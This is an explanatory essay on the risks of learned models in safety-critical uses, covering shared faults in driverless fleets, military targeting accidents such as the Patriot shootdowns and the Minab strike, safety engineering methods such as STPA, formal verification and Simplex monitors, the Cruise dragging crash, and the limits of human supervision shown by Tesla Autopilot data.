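Risk depends on how many people each failure harms as well as how often failures happen, and figures such as crashes per million miles measure only the frequency. The road and medical failures described so far mostly hurt one person or a few. A much larger accident would usually happen only if many machines failed together, or if one machine that many people depend on failed.

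### Failing together

A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail for the same reason. Brakes wear out at different rates in different cars, so they rarely fail on the same day. But a company that runs self-driving cars usually installs the same AI model in all of them, and a situation that makes the model fail in one car is likely to make it fail in the others.

Suppose a company has 4,000 driverless cars in a city, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a storm. On average, four cars fail per storm. That average is the same whether the cars fail independently or share one fault that a rare kind of storm sets off in all of them, but the two fleets behave very differently:

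| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per storm | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that no car fails in a storm | 2% | 99.9% |
| Chance of between one and nine failures | 97% | 0 |
| Chance that all 4,000 fail | Practically 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of 50 storms in a row without a failure | Practically 0 | 95% |

A shared fault is worse even if the average number of crashes is the same. A city's ambulances and hospitals can cope with four crashes at once, but after 4,000 many injured people would die waiting for treatment.

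A shared fault is also much harder to find. With independent faults, the company would see about 200 failures in 50 storms and could learn from them, but with a shared fault it would probably see none. A bigger fleet doesn't help much, because 4,000 identical cars in one storm test the shared fault only once. By the rule of 3/F, showing that such a fault strikes in fewer than one storm in 1,000 takes about 3,000 storms without a failure, whether the company has 40 cars or 4,000. So a large fleet's mileage is weaker evidence against this kind of accident than the formula suggests if every mile is counted as a separate test.

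Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns. Cars in the same storm are on different streets, and some failures only make a car stop at the kerb. A shared flaw can hurt many people at the same moment only if something triggers it in many places at once. Waymo's recalls covered thousands of cars because they all ran the same software, but the cars encountered school buses at different times, and the company could update the whole fleet after the first reports.

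Arnold and Toner invented several cases in which a single trigger causes many failures at once. In one, a company updates its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face near the windscreen, just as buses in several cities start carrying advertisements showing Bruce Springsteen's face. The taxis brake suddenly near the buses and cause thousands of collisions. In another, the start of the new year causes the software that directs New York's ambulances to send them to a few hospitals in Queens.

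### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces have decades of experience with machines that can kill by mistake. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 batteries of Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. But Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

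The system's automatic mode did not come from machine learning. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot for decades as an army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

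In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

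The number of friendly flights was a large part of the problem. The allies made 41,000 flights, and if every battery had tracked every one, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. At an error rate of one in a million, that would mean two or three shootdowns. Friendly flights also outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very accurate classifier would produce some false targets for every few real ones. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements.

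All the batteries had the same flawed arrangements, but the conditions in which these led to a shootdown were rare. Automation was only part of the cause. The Defense Science Board also blamed both poor communication among air-defence systems and the signals that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, which had already performed badly in training.

Conventional software has contributed to larger losses. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how the military buys and develops software, groups the Patriot cases with the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and the USS John McCain, which lost ten sailors when it hit an oil tanker in 2017. The navy initially blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. These accidents show how deadly automation can be in weapons and ships,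 but we can learn little from them about the particular weaknesses of learned models.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October, Pentagon officials were still planning to withhold their report until after the midterms at the earliest. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, many of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

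The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade, including walls separating the school from the base, and an analyst noted some of them in 2019. But the note was in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

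US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose targets. Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site of the Minab school strike (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

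It is still unclear whether an AI model made a mistake here. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude may have suggested the school, but the published reporting does not establish that.

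However, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts, built into the target-development platform, to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the software gave the warning that some staff were supposedly relying on it to give. Both accounts could be true if the alerts only marked a record as old and staff trusted Maven to notice that the site had changed. The official report should settle this.

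AI could have made the strike more likely even if no model misidentified the school, because it increased the number of targets that planners could approve in a day. Suppose that one target record in 500 is badly out of date. Planners who approve 50 targets a day would hit a wrong target about every ten days, and may learn from it before the next mistake. At 1,000 a day, they would hit about two on the first day.

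Exposure to any fault in Maven itself is also growing. More than 100,000 military personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A government audit found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

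Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies, and they have reportedly found some. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested models from eight companies. Many regularly identified the Minab school as a military objective from satellite images taken as recently as 2025. These were simulations, and Anthropic and OpenAI say that such uses break their rules. The results are still a reason not to rely too heavily on such checks, because if models from different companies make the same mistake, using one to check another will catch fewer errors than expected. Separately written programs likewise tend to fail on the same inputs.

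People also make these mistakes without AI, and commentators can be too quick to blame it. On 2 March, three American F-15E jets were shot down over Kuwait, and all six aviators survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the incident to AI in its title. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter. If they are right, the most likely explanation is ordinary human error.

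### Aircraft, power grids and emergency services

A single failure in an airliner, a power grid or an emergency service could also kill many people. The National Academies committee describes how machine learning can help grid operators forecast demand, schedule maintenance and manage power plants and transmission lines. In emergency services, it can help to dispatch officers, predict floods and time evacuations. The committee was describing potential as much as current practice, and it surveyed benefits rather than accidents, so its survey can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

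The danger of a mistake depends on whether the software advises people or acts directly. If a model predicts tomorrow's demand for electricity wrongly, operators may have hours to start another power plant. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented cases, the software controls the plants itself. An engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, which the software interprets as a huge oversupply of power. It shuts down several plants within seconds and blacks out a region. In a follow-up case, the company has trained the software to discard bad data, but nobody included wear and tear in its objective. During a heat wave, it drives the turbines past their physical limits, and dozens fail.

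These scenarios are plausible, but a company could prevent both with simple limits on how fast the software may shut down plants and how hard it may run them. Regulators introduced similar limits in finance, circuit breakers that halt trading, after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated high-speed trading is thought to have contributed.

Aviation has strict requirements. Engineers often grade safety functions from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The National Academies committee suggests that traffic lights might need level 1, while an airliner's flight-control computers need level 4. Researchers have also applied mathematical verification to small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a warning that strict rules don't help if a manufacturer under pressure gets a flawed design approved.

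### The dispute over scale

Arnold and Toner expect AI accidents to become far more common and destructive unless governments act. They argue that AI, unlike space shuttles and nuclear plants, will be nearly everywhere, so even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur somewhere. They also expect competition to push companies and armies to deploy flawed systems, which people will trust because they usually work. They accept that a few sensitive industries may resist this pressure for some time.

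Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will spread over decades rather than years wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because companies must first show that it works in less critical settings. They want safety regulation where market pressure isn't enough. They compare AI to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators penalized them for it.

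Driverless cars are their best example. The technology took more than two decades to develop, and the companies with worse safety records did worse commercially. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader. The road deaths described earlier also happened one or two at a time. That fits this view better than Arnold and Toner's.

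Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from medicine is weaker. They argue that complex models spread slowly because it's hard to anticipate every condition of use, and they cite the Epic sepsis alert as an example. But hospitals adopted that model widely before outsiders published a test of it, and many kept using it for years afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor reported no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but the use of ChatGPT for health questions looks like one.

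Narayanan and Kapoor do recognise that regulation works less well when it is hard to trace a harm to a product. After a car crash, everyone can see which car was involved. Researchers still disagree about the harm from social media, and regulators have been slow to act on it. Missed diagnoses and bad advice from chatbots are closer to social media than to car crashes in how easily the harm can be traced.

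*AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI because much of it is classified and it needs a separate analysis. That's a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means the essay's reassurance doesn't cover Minab, or the kind of system in which a mistake can most easily kill a hundred people. The essay concedes that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and proposes preventing such concentration. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts its point about slow adoption in safety-critical fields but argues that it understates AI's impact overall.

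Arnold and Toner's forecast goes further beyond the evidence. Their cases of mass death are invented, including one in which a missile-defence system mistakes glare for an attack and provokes a Chinese strike. The real AI accidents they list are far smaller. They are right that more use means more failures at a given failure rate, but this doesn't show that the failures will be large, or that the rate will stay the same as companies learn from early accidents.

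Learning from early accidents is the main reason to expect accidents to stay small, and whether it works depends on the kind of fault. If cars fail independently, or if a shared flaw shows up at different times in different places, early accidents warn companies and regulators while the harm is still limited. A shared fault with a rare, shared trigger gives no such warning, as with the fleet that has a 95 percent chance of a clean record after 50 storms. Slow adoption still helps, because fewer machines are exposed when the trigger comes. But a company may also expand because of a clean record, so the fleet may be at its largest when the fault appears.

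## Designing systems that stay safe when a model is wrong

If a system can have a deadly fault despite a clean record, its makers need designs that protect people while the fault is still there. Premise 6 is that known safeguards reduce the risk without removing it. Engineers have long built safe machines from unreliable parts, and Shah and colleagues expect the same methods to drastically reduce the risk from AI mistakes. Whether they are right depends on how well each method works when the unreliable part is a model.

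The methods can be sorted into four strategies that Varshney borrowed from older engineering fields, and Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate them with familiar machines. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, as in an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. Safety reserves make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. Safe failure means that a machine ends up in a harmless state when it fails, like a train that stops when its driver lets go of a switch. Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and warning signs, lie outside the machine.

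### Working back from the harm

Engineers first have to work out what could go wrong. They can reason forward from a component's mistake or backward from an accident. STPA, a backward method that Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as chains of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists its five steps, which for a car that brakes for pedestrians might go like this:

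1. Define the loss and the hazard. The loss is a pedestrian's death or injury. The hazard is a car heading for a person and too close to stop.
2. Draw the control structure. Cameras and radar feed a detector, the detector feeds a planner, the planner commands the brakes, and wheel sensors report the speed.
3. List the unsafe commands. The brake command may be missing, late or released too soon, or it may come when nobody is there, so that the car behind runs into this one.
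4. Ask how each could happen. A command may be late because the detector misses dark clothing, because its label for the person keeps changing, or because engineers added a pause to suppress false alarms.
5. Turn the answers into requirements.

The requirements need numbers. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 13.4 metres per second. If the system takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car travels about 7 metres before braking and 15 while braking. So the detector must find the person at least 22 metres away. Each cause in step 4 gets a safeguard. A second type of sensor helps with dark clothing, a rule to brake for any object in the car's path makes the object's label less important, and a separate simple brake can act during the pause. The last two would have addressed what went wrong in Tempe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson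 and colleagues, 2022) gives a full safety argument for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake.

Hazard analysis is slow and needs experts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that engineers use STPA, a hazard analysis method, mainly in fields such as aviation, where failures can kill. According to the textbook chapter *Safety*, no method guarantees a complete list of hazards, because the list depends on what people can imagine.

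### Leaving the hazard out

The simplest way to remove a hazard is to keep the system away from it. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict where a system works to make it safe enough, whereas machine-learning researchers want models that work everywhere. Driverless-car companies widely restrict where their cars operate. When Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes, taking the cars off freeways removed the hazard at once.

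Restricting a system to permitted conditions makes it somewhat less useful, and the system must also detect when it has left those conditions. A car that may drive only in clear weather needs a fog detector. The National Academies committee notes that if this detector is a learned model, it will make errors too.

Makers can also choose a model that people can read. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a system that used a list of rules to predict which IBM employees would resign. When the team read the rules, they found that some relied on contracts that obliged staff from acquired companies to stay for a fixed time, a pattern that would not last. A model for hospital patients could contain the same kind of flaw. Explaining a complex model after the fact is weaker protection, because the explanation is not the rule that the model applies. Readable rules suit tables of patient data but not pictures.

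A stronger method is to prove that a model cannot make a particular error. The best-known case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers replaced a large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five pieces of advice (no action needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked statements such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that no action is needed". Testing can't prove such statements because there are too many combinations of distance, angle and speed to try.

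The proof relies on the fact that each of a network's 300 artificial neurons either passes on its input unchanged or, if the input is negative, outputs zero. If we knew which of the two every neuron was doing, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm could determine whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Katz and colleagues' solver works on all of them together and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. It proved many of the rules, and for others it found an input that broke the rule, which is just as useful to an engineer. Some checks ran out of time.

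The aircraft networks were easy to write rules for because their inputs are physical quantities. Camera pictures offer no such quantities, so proofs about image models usually concern local robustness. For a given picture x, a model f and a small distance ε, the claim is:

if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

In words, every picture x′ that differs from x by less than ε gets the same label, though that label may still be wrong. Checking one picture can take as much computing as several thousand ordinary predictions, according to *Safety*, which is too slow for most products. Solvers have improved greatly since 2017, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach. Proof is an option for small networks with measurable inputs, but so far it is used mainly in research and prototypes.

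### Keeping a margin

The 22-metre stopping distance calculated above assumes a dry road. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 29 metres to stop. An engineer who knows that the detector is reliable only up to 22 metres can keep the car safe by slowing it to 25 miles per hour in the rain. The National Academies committee recommends the same approach whenever a model is uncertain, and says a car should keep well away from anything unfamiliar that might move.

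Training can include a reserve too. Engineers can choose the model with the lowest error under the worst mix of cases they consider plausible, rather than the lowest average error under one expected mix. After such training, the imaging model whose error rate rose from 1.3 to 6.8 percent at a new hospital would probably do better there and slightly worse at the old one. This protects only against mixes that the engineers thought to include.

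Extra sensors are the most common backup in deployed cars. A second identical camera helps if the first one breaks, but if both feed the same model, the model will make the same mistakes with each. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or different types of sensor. Lidar measures the distance to solid objects without having to recognise them, and radar works in the dark. Different sensors' errors are still not independent, so engineers can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail at once. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer people, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms.

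Conformal prediction adds a margin to the model's answer. Instead of one label, the system gives a set of labels that is large enough to include the correct one with a chosen frequency. Suppose the makers accept a miss rate, α, of 10 percent. They take n cases that the model did not train on and whose correct labels they know. Each case gets a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score marks a bad prediction. They then sort the scores and choose a cutoff:

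q = the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the set includes every label whose score would be q or less.

With 19 cases, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every label that the model rates at least 20 percent likely. If the model gives a new picture 55 percent for pedestrian, 30 for cyclist and 15 for lamp post, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, and the car should be ready for either.

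The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among them. The score is within the cutoff at 18 of those 20 ranks, so the probability is 90 percent. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces larger sets.

Even when nothing changes between testing and use, the guarantee holds only on average. If one picture in 20 is taken at night, a system could include the correct label 92 percent of the time by day and 52 percent at night and still reach 90 percent overall. The guarantee also requires a lot of data when the miss rate must be tiny. For a rate of one in a billion, the makers would need about a billion labelled cases. With far fewer, the system would have to include every possible label.

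The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, because new cases no longer come from the same source. If the makers collected their 19 cases by day and 40 percent of night-time pictures have scores above the 0.80 cutoff, the sets will contain the correct label only 60 percent of the time at night, without any warning. Engineers can keep adjusting the cutoff as conditions change, but only if they have correct answers. A hospital often gets them within weeks, while a carmaker may never learn what its car passed. Conformal prediction is popular among researchers but seems rare in safety-critical products.

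### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way for a model to fail safely is to give no answer and pass the case to a person. Systems usually do this when the model's confidence is low. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this misses strange cases. Suppose a model separates bicycles from cars by width, with the boundary at 1.2 metres. Its confidence will be low for a cargo tricycle about that wide. But a house on a trailer, 5 metres wide, is so far past the boundary that the model will classify it as a car with very high confidence.

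A separate check for unfamiliar inputs can catch the house. It measures how far the model's internal features for a new input are from those of the training examples, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Here the only feature is width, and no training example was close to 5 metres wide. The check would still miss the horse-drawn cart described earlier, because the cart is as wide as a car, so its distance from the training examples is close to zero.

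The threshold also has to keep false alarms rare. In a car that processes ten pictures a second, a check that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but the car may not have time to wait for them. To estimate how often the check misses unfamiliar objects, engineers can leave a known category, such as motorcycles, out of the training data and see how often the check flags it. Objects that the engineers didn't anticipate may be harder to detect than motorcycles.

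*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes self-driving vehicles that follow a human-driven one and use a model to read speed-limit signs. When a sign looks too different from the model's training pictures, the vehicles switch to a simpler form of cruise control that doesn't rely on the model. The researchers tested this design only in simulation.

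### Handing over to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor can protect people without judging whether the model is right. It checks whether a simple backup could still prevent an accident if the model is wrong. The usual design, Simplex, began as a way to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a capable controller that nobody can verify, a simple one that engineers have checked, and a monitor that switches between them. In the braking example, it would repeat these steps ten times a second:

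1. The learned controller proposes a command for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor calculates the car's position and speed after that command.
3. It compares the distance that the simple controller would then need to stop with the distance to the nearest object ahead.
4. If there is enough room, the learned command goes through. If not, the simple controller brakes.
5. Once the car is stable and safe again, the learned controller takes back control.

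At 30 miles per hour on a dry road, the system would switch to the simple brake controller about 23 metres from the object, which is the stopping distance plus the metre or so that the car covers in a tenth of a second. Engineers need to verify only the stopping calculation and the brake controller, which are a small amount of ordinary code.

The learned controller has only as much freedom as the engineers' calculations allow. If they can guarantee only the braking possible on wet roads, the monitor will also step in at about 30 metres on dry roads, and the car will brake for people it could safely have driven closer to. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, relax this limit by recalculating the safe region for current conditions as the machine runs. Their design kept the system safe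 when they deliberately introduced faults. They also note that a rival method, which corrects the learned commands instead of switching controllers, can make the commands oscillate rapidly.

Step 3 is the weak point for cars. A robot following a marked path mostly needs to track its own position, but a car must locate people using sensors and models that may be making the mistake the monitor is supposed to catch. Some researchers therefore apply the same idea to perception, pairing a learned detector with a simpler one that detects only obstacles.

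From what companies disclose, self-driving cars on the road rely mostly on simpler measures, such as limits on where they drive, several types of sensor, hand-written fallbacks and remote staff they can ask for help. Certified monitors for learned controllers and distance-based checks for unfamiliar inputs appear mainly in papers.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise's driverless taxis had different fallbacks depending on how serious a fault was. A car with a minor fault could finish its trip, one with a more serious fault would pull over, and one whose main driving software had failed completely would stop quickly in its lane. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, one of these cars made a pedestrian's injuries worse by pulling over.

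The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) released, found that the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but had checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path.

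The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. To avoid her, the car would have had to command the brakes at that instant, but it did so about half a second later. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024) is more critical. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, he points out that the car had sped up from about 5 to 13 miles per hour while she was walking across its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Both may be right, since a more cautious car would have been going more slowly when she fell.

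One safeguard did work. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but it braked anyway because it detected something in the road. The car hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

Whether the software then kept the car in place or pulled it over depended on where the impact had been. Just before the crash, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software classified the crash as a side impact, which it treated as less serious than a frontal one, and started to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

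A different monitor stopped the Cruise robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian farther. Her body was holding back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so this was a functional insufficiency, meaning a limitation of the design rather than a malfunction.

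The fallback caused harm because it relied on the same tracking that had just failed. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the extra sensor didn't help because the software never identified them. Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least possible risk.

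Stopping isn't always safe either, as when a Waymo halted on US 101. But after a car hits something that might be a person, staying put usually blocks a lane for a few minutes, while moving may kill somebody. A sensible fallback would be for the car to wait until a person has looked, which doesn't require the software to understand what happened. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move after a collision.

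Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month because moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Cruise told the agency that its updated software would have kept the car still, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The fix is simple, and a hazard analysis of what could go wrong if the brakes were released too soon might have found it earlier. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". Koopman responds that developers' sense of what is reasonable shouldn't override a methodical analysis.

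### Procedures around the machine

Procedural safeguards are the easiest to adopt and probably also to neglect. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Cruise also kept its other cars running because its chief executive regarded the crash as an extremely rare event. These lapses could have delayed help for the woman and left the same software driving cars around the city, although they did not affect how the car behaved in the crash.

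Some procedures are specific to machine learning. The National Academies committee wants the people who test a system to be separate from those who build it, and to collect their own data, because a team that overlooks a situation in training will probably overlook it in testing too. It also wants several teams to write the requirements independently, so that disagreements reveal gaps. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest publishing the data so that outsiders can look for problems, though few companies would give away data useful to competitors.

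The committee considers it essential, for any system used in an open world, to keep detecting new situations, collecting data on them, retraining the system and testing it again. Driverless-car companies already do a version of this through recalls and software updates. This process can fix only problems that somebody has noticed, often after a crash or a near miss, and the first fix may not work, as Waymo found with school buses.

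## Relying on people to catch the errors

In the Cruise crash, the safer fallback would have been to wait until a person had looked. The most common safeguard for learned systems is much more demanding for people, because someone has to watch the machine all the time and step in when it is wrong. Drivers do this when driver assistance steers and brakes for them, and radiologists do it when software marks up a scan.

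Two habits make people less reliable at catching a machine's errors. Automation bias means accepting its wrong output, and complacency means no longer checking that output carefully. A radiologist shows automation bias if she correctly judges a scan to be clear but changes her mind because the software wrongly flags a problem. A colleague who stops looking closely at scans the software has marked as clear is complacent. A reminder to look again may help the colleague, but it probably won't help the first radiologist, who had already examined the scan.

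### Why rare errors get through

Suppose a model is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a person checks each one. While she is alert, she catches 90 percent of the errors, so errors get through in 1 of every 10,000 cases. After a long run without errors, she catches only 30 percent, so they get through in 7 of every 10,000, even though the model is no less accurate.

A drop like that is plausible. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. They weren't professional screeners, but the errors in the example above are ten times rarer than the tools were in the second case.

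A checker who sees 50 cases a day would meet an error about once a month, so she gets little practice at catching them, and she may never learn about the ones she missed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that people's reliance on a system grows with each satisfactory use, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They offer no new data, but their argument fits the luggage experiment. Checking also starts to look like a waste of time, because at two minutes a case even an alert checker spends about 37 hours for every error she catches.

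So a more accurate model can make the whole system less safe. If an older model erred in 20 of 10,000 cases and its checker stayed alert, 2 of those errors got through. The model above makes half as many errors, but 7 in 10,000 cases go wrong if the checker's attention lapses. This effect is limited because a checker who adds no errors of her own can at worst catch nothing. A model with a tenth of the older one's errors would therefore be at least as safe as the older model with its alert checker, even if nobody checked its work.

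### Drivers who must stay ready

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested on a track how well people supervise a car that drives itself almost perfectly. Seventy-six people were told about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, then rode in it for about half an hour before a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane. Reminders had kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of them (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

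The largest body of evidence from real roads concerns Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and excludes about half because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. The other 467 fall into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car slid off a slippery road. In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, often by turning the wheel a little, and the car left the road.

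Of the frontal crashes in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 13 were fatal. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in an earlier set of 11 crashes, drivers took no evasive action even though the cars had detected hands on the wheel.

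These figures show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to work out how often, because they leave out every case in which the driver prevented a crash. Tesla also doesn't know of every crash. It mostly receives data on those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on drivers, combined with a design that encouraged trust, led to foreseeable misuse. Tesla recalled all 2.03 million affected cars in December 2023. The recall's software update made the alerts larger and suspended Autopilot for a week after a driver's third "strike", according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

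By January 2026 nearly 99 percent of the cars had the update (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026), but it is doubtful how much it achieved. NHTSA opened an investigation within months of the update's release. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 later crashes and notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency's tests found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. In September 2026 a congressman cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*.

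Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles traffic lights and lane changes but still requires a fully attentive driver. One federal investigation concerns its crashes in poor visibility, such as glare or dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a separate check is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the check missed the problem or the car warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and is examining six more incidents (NHTSA, 2026).

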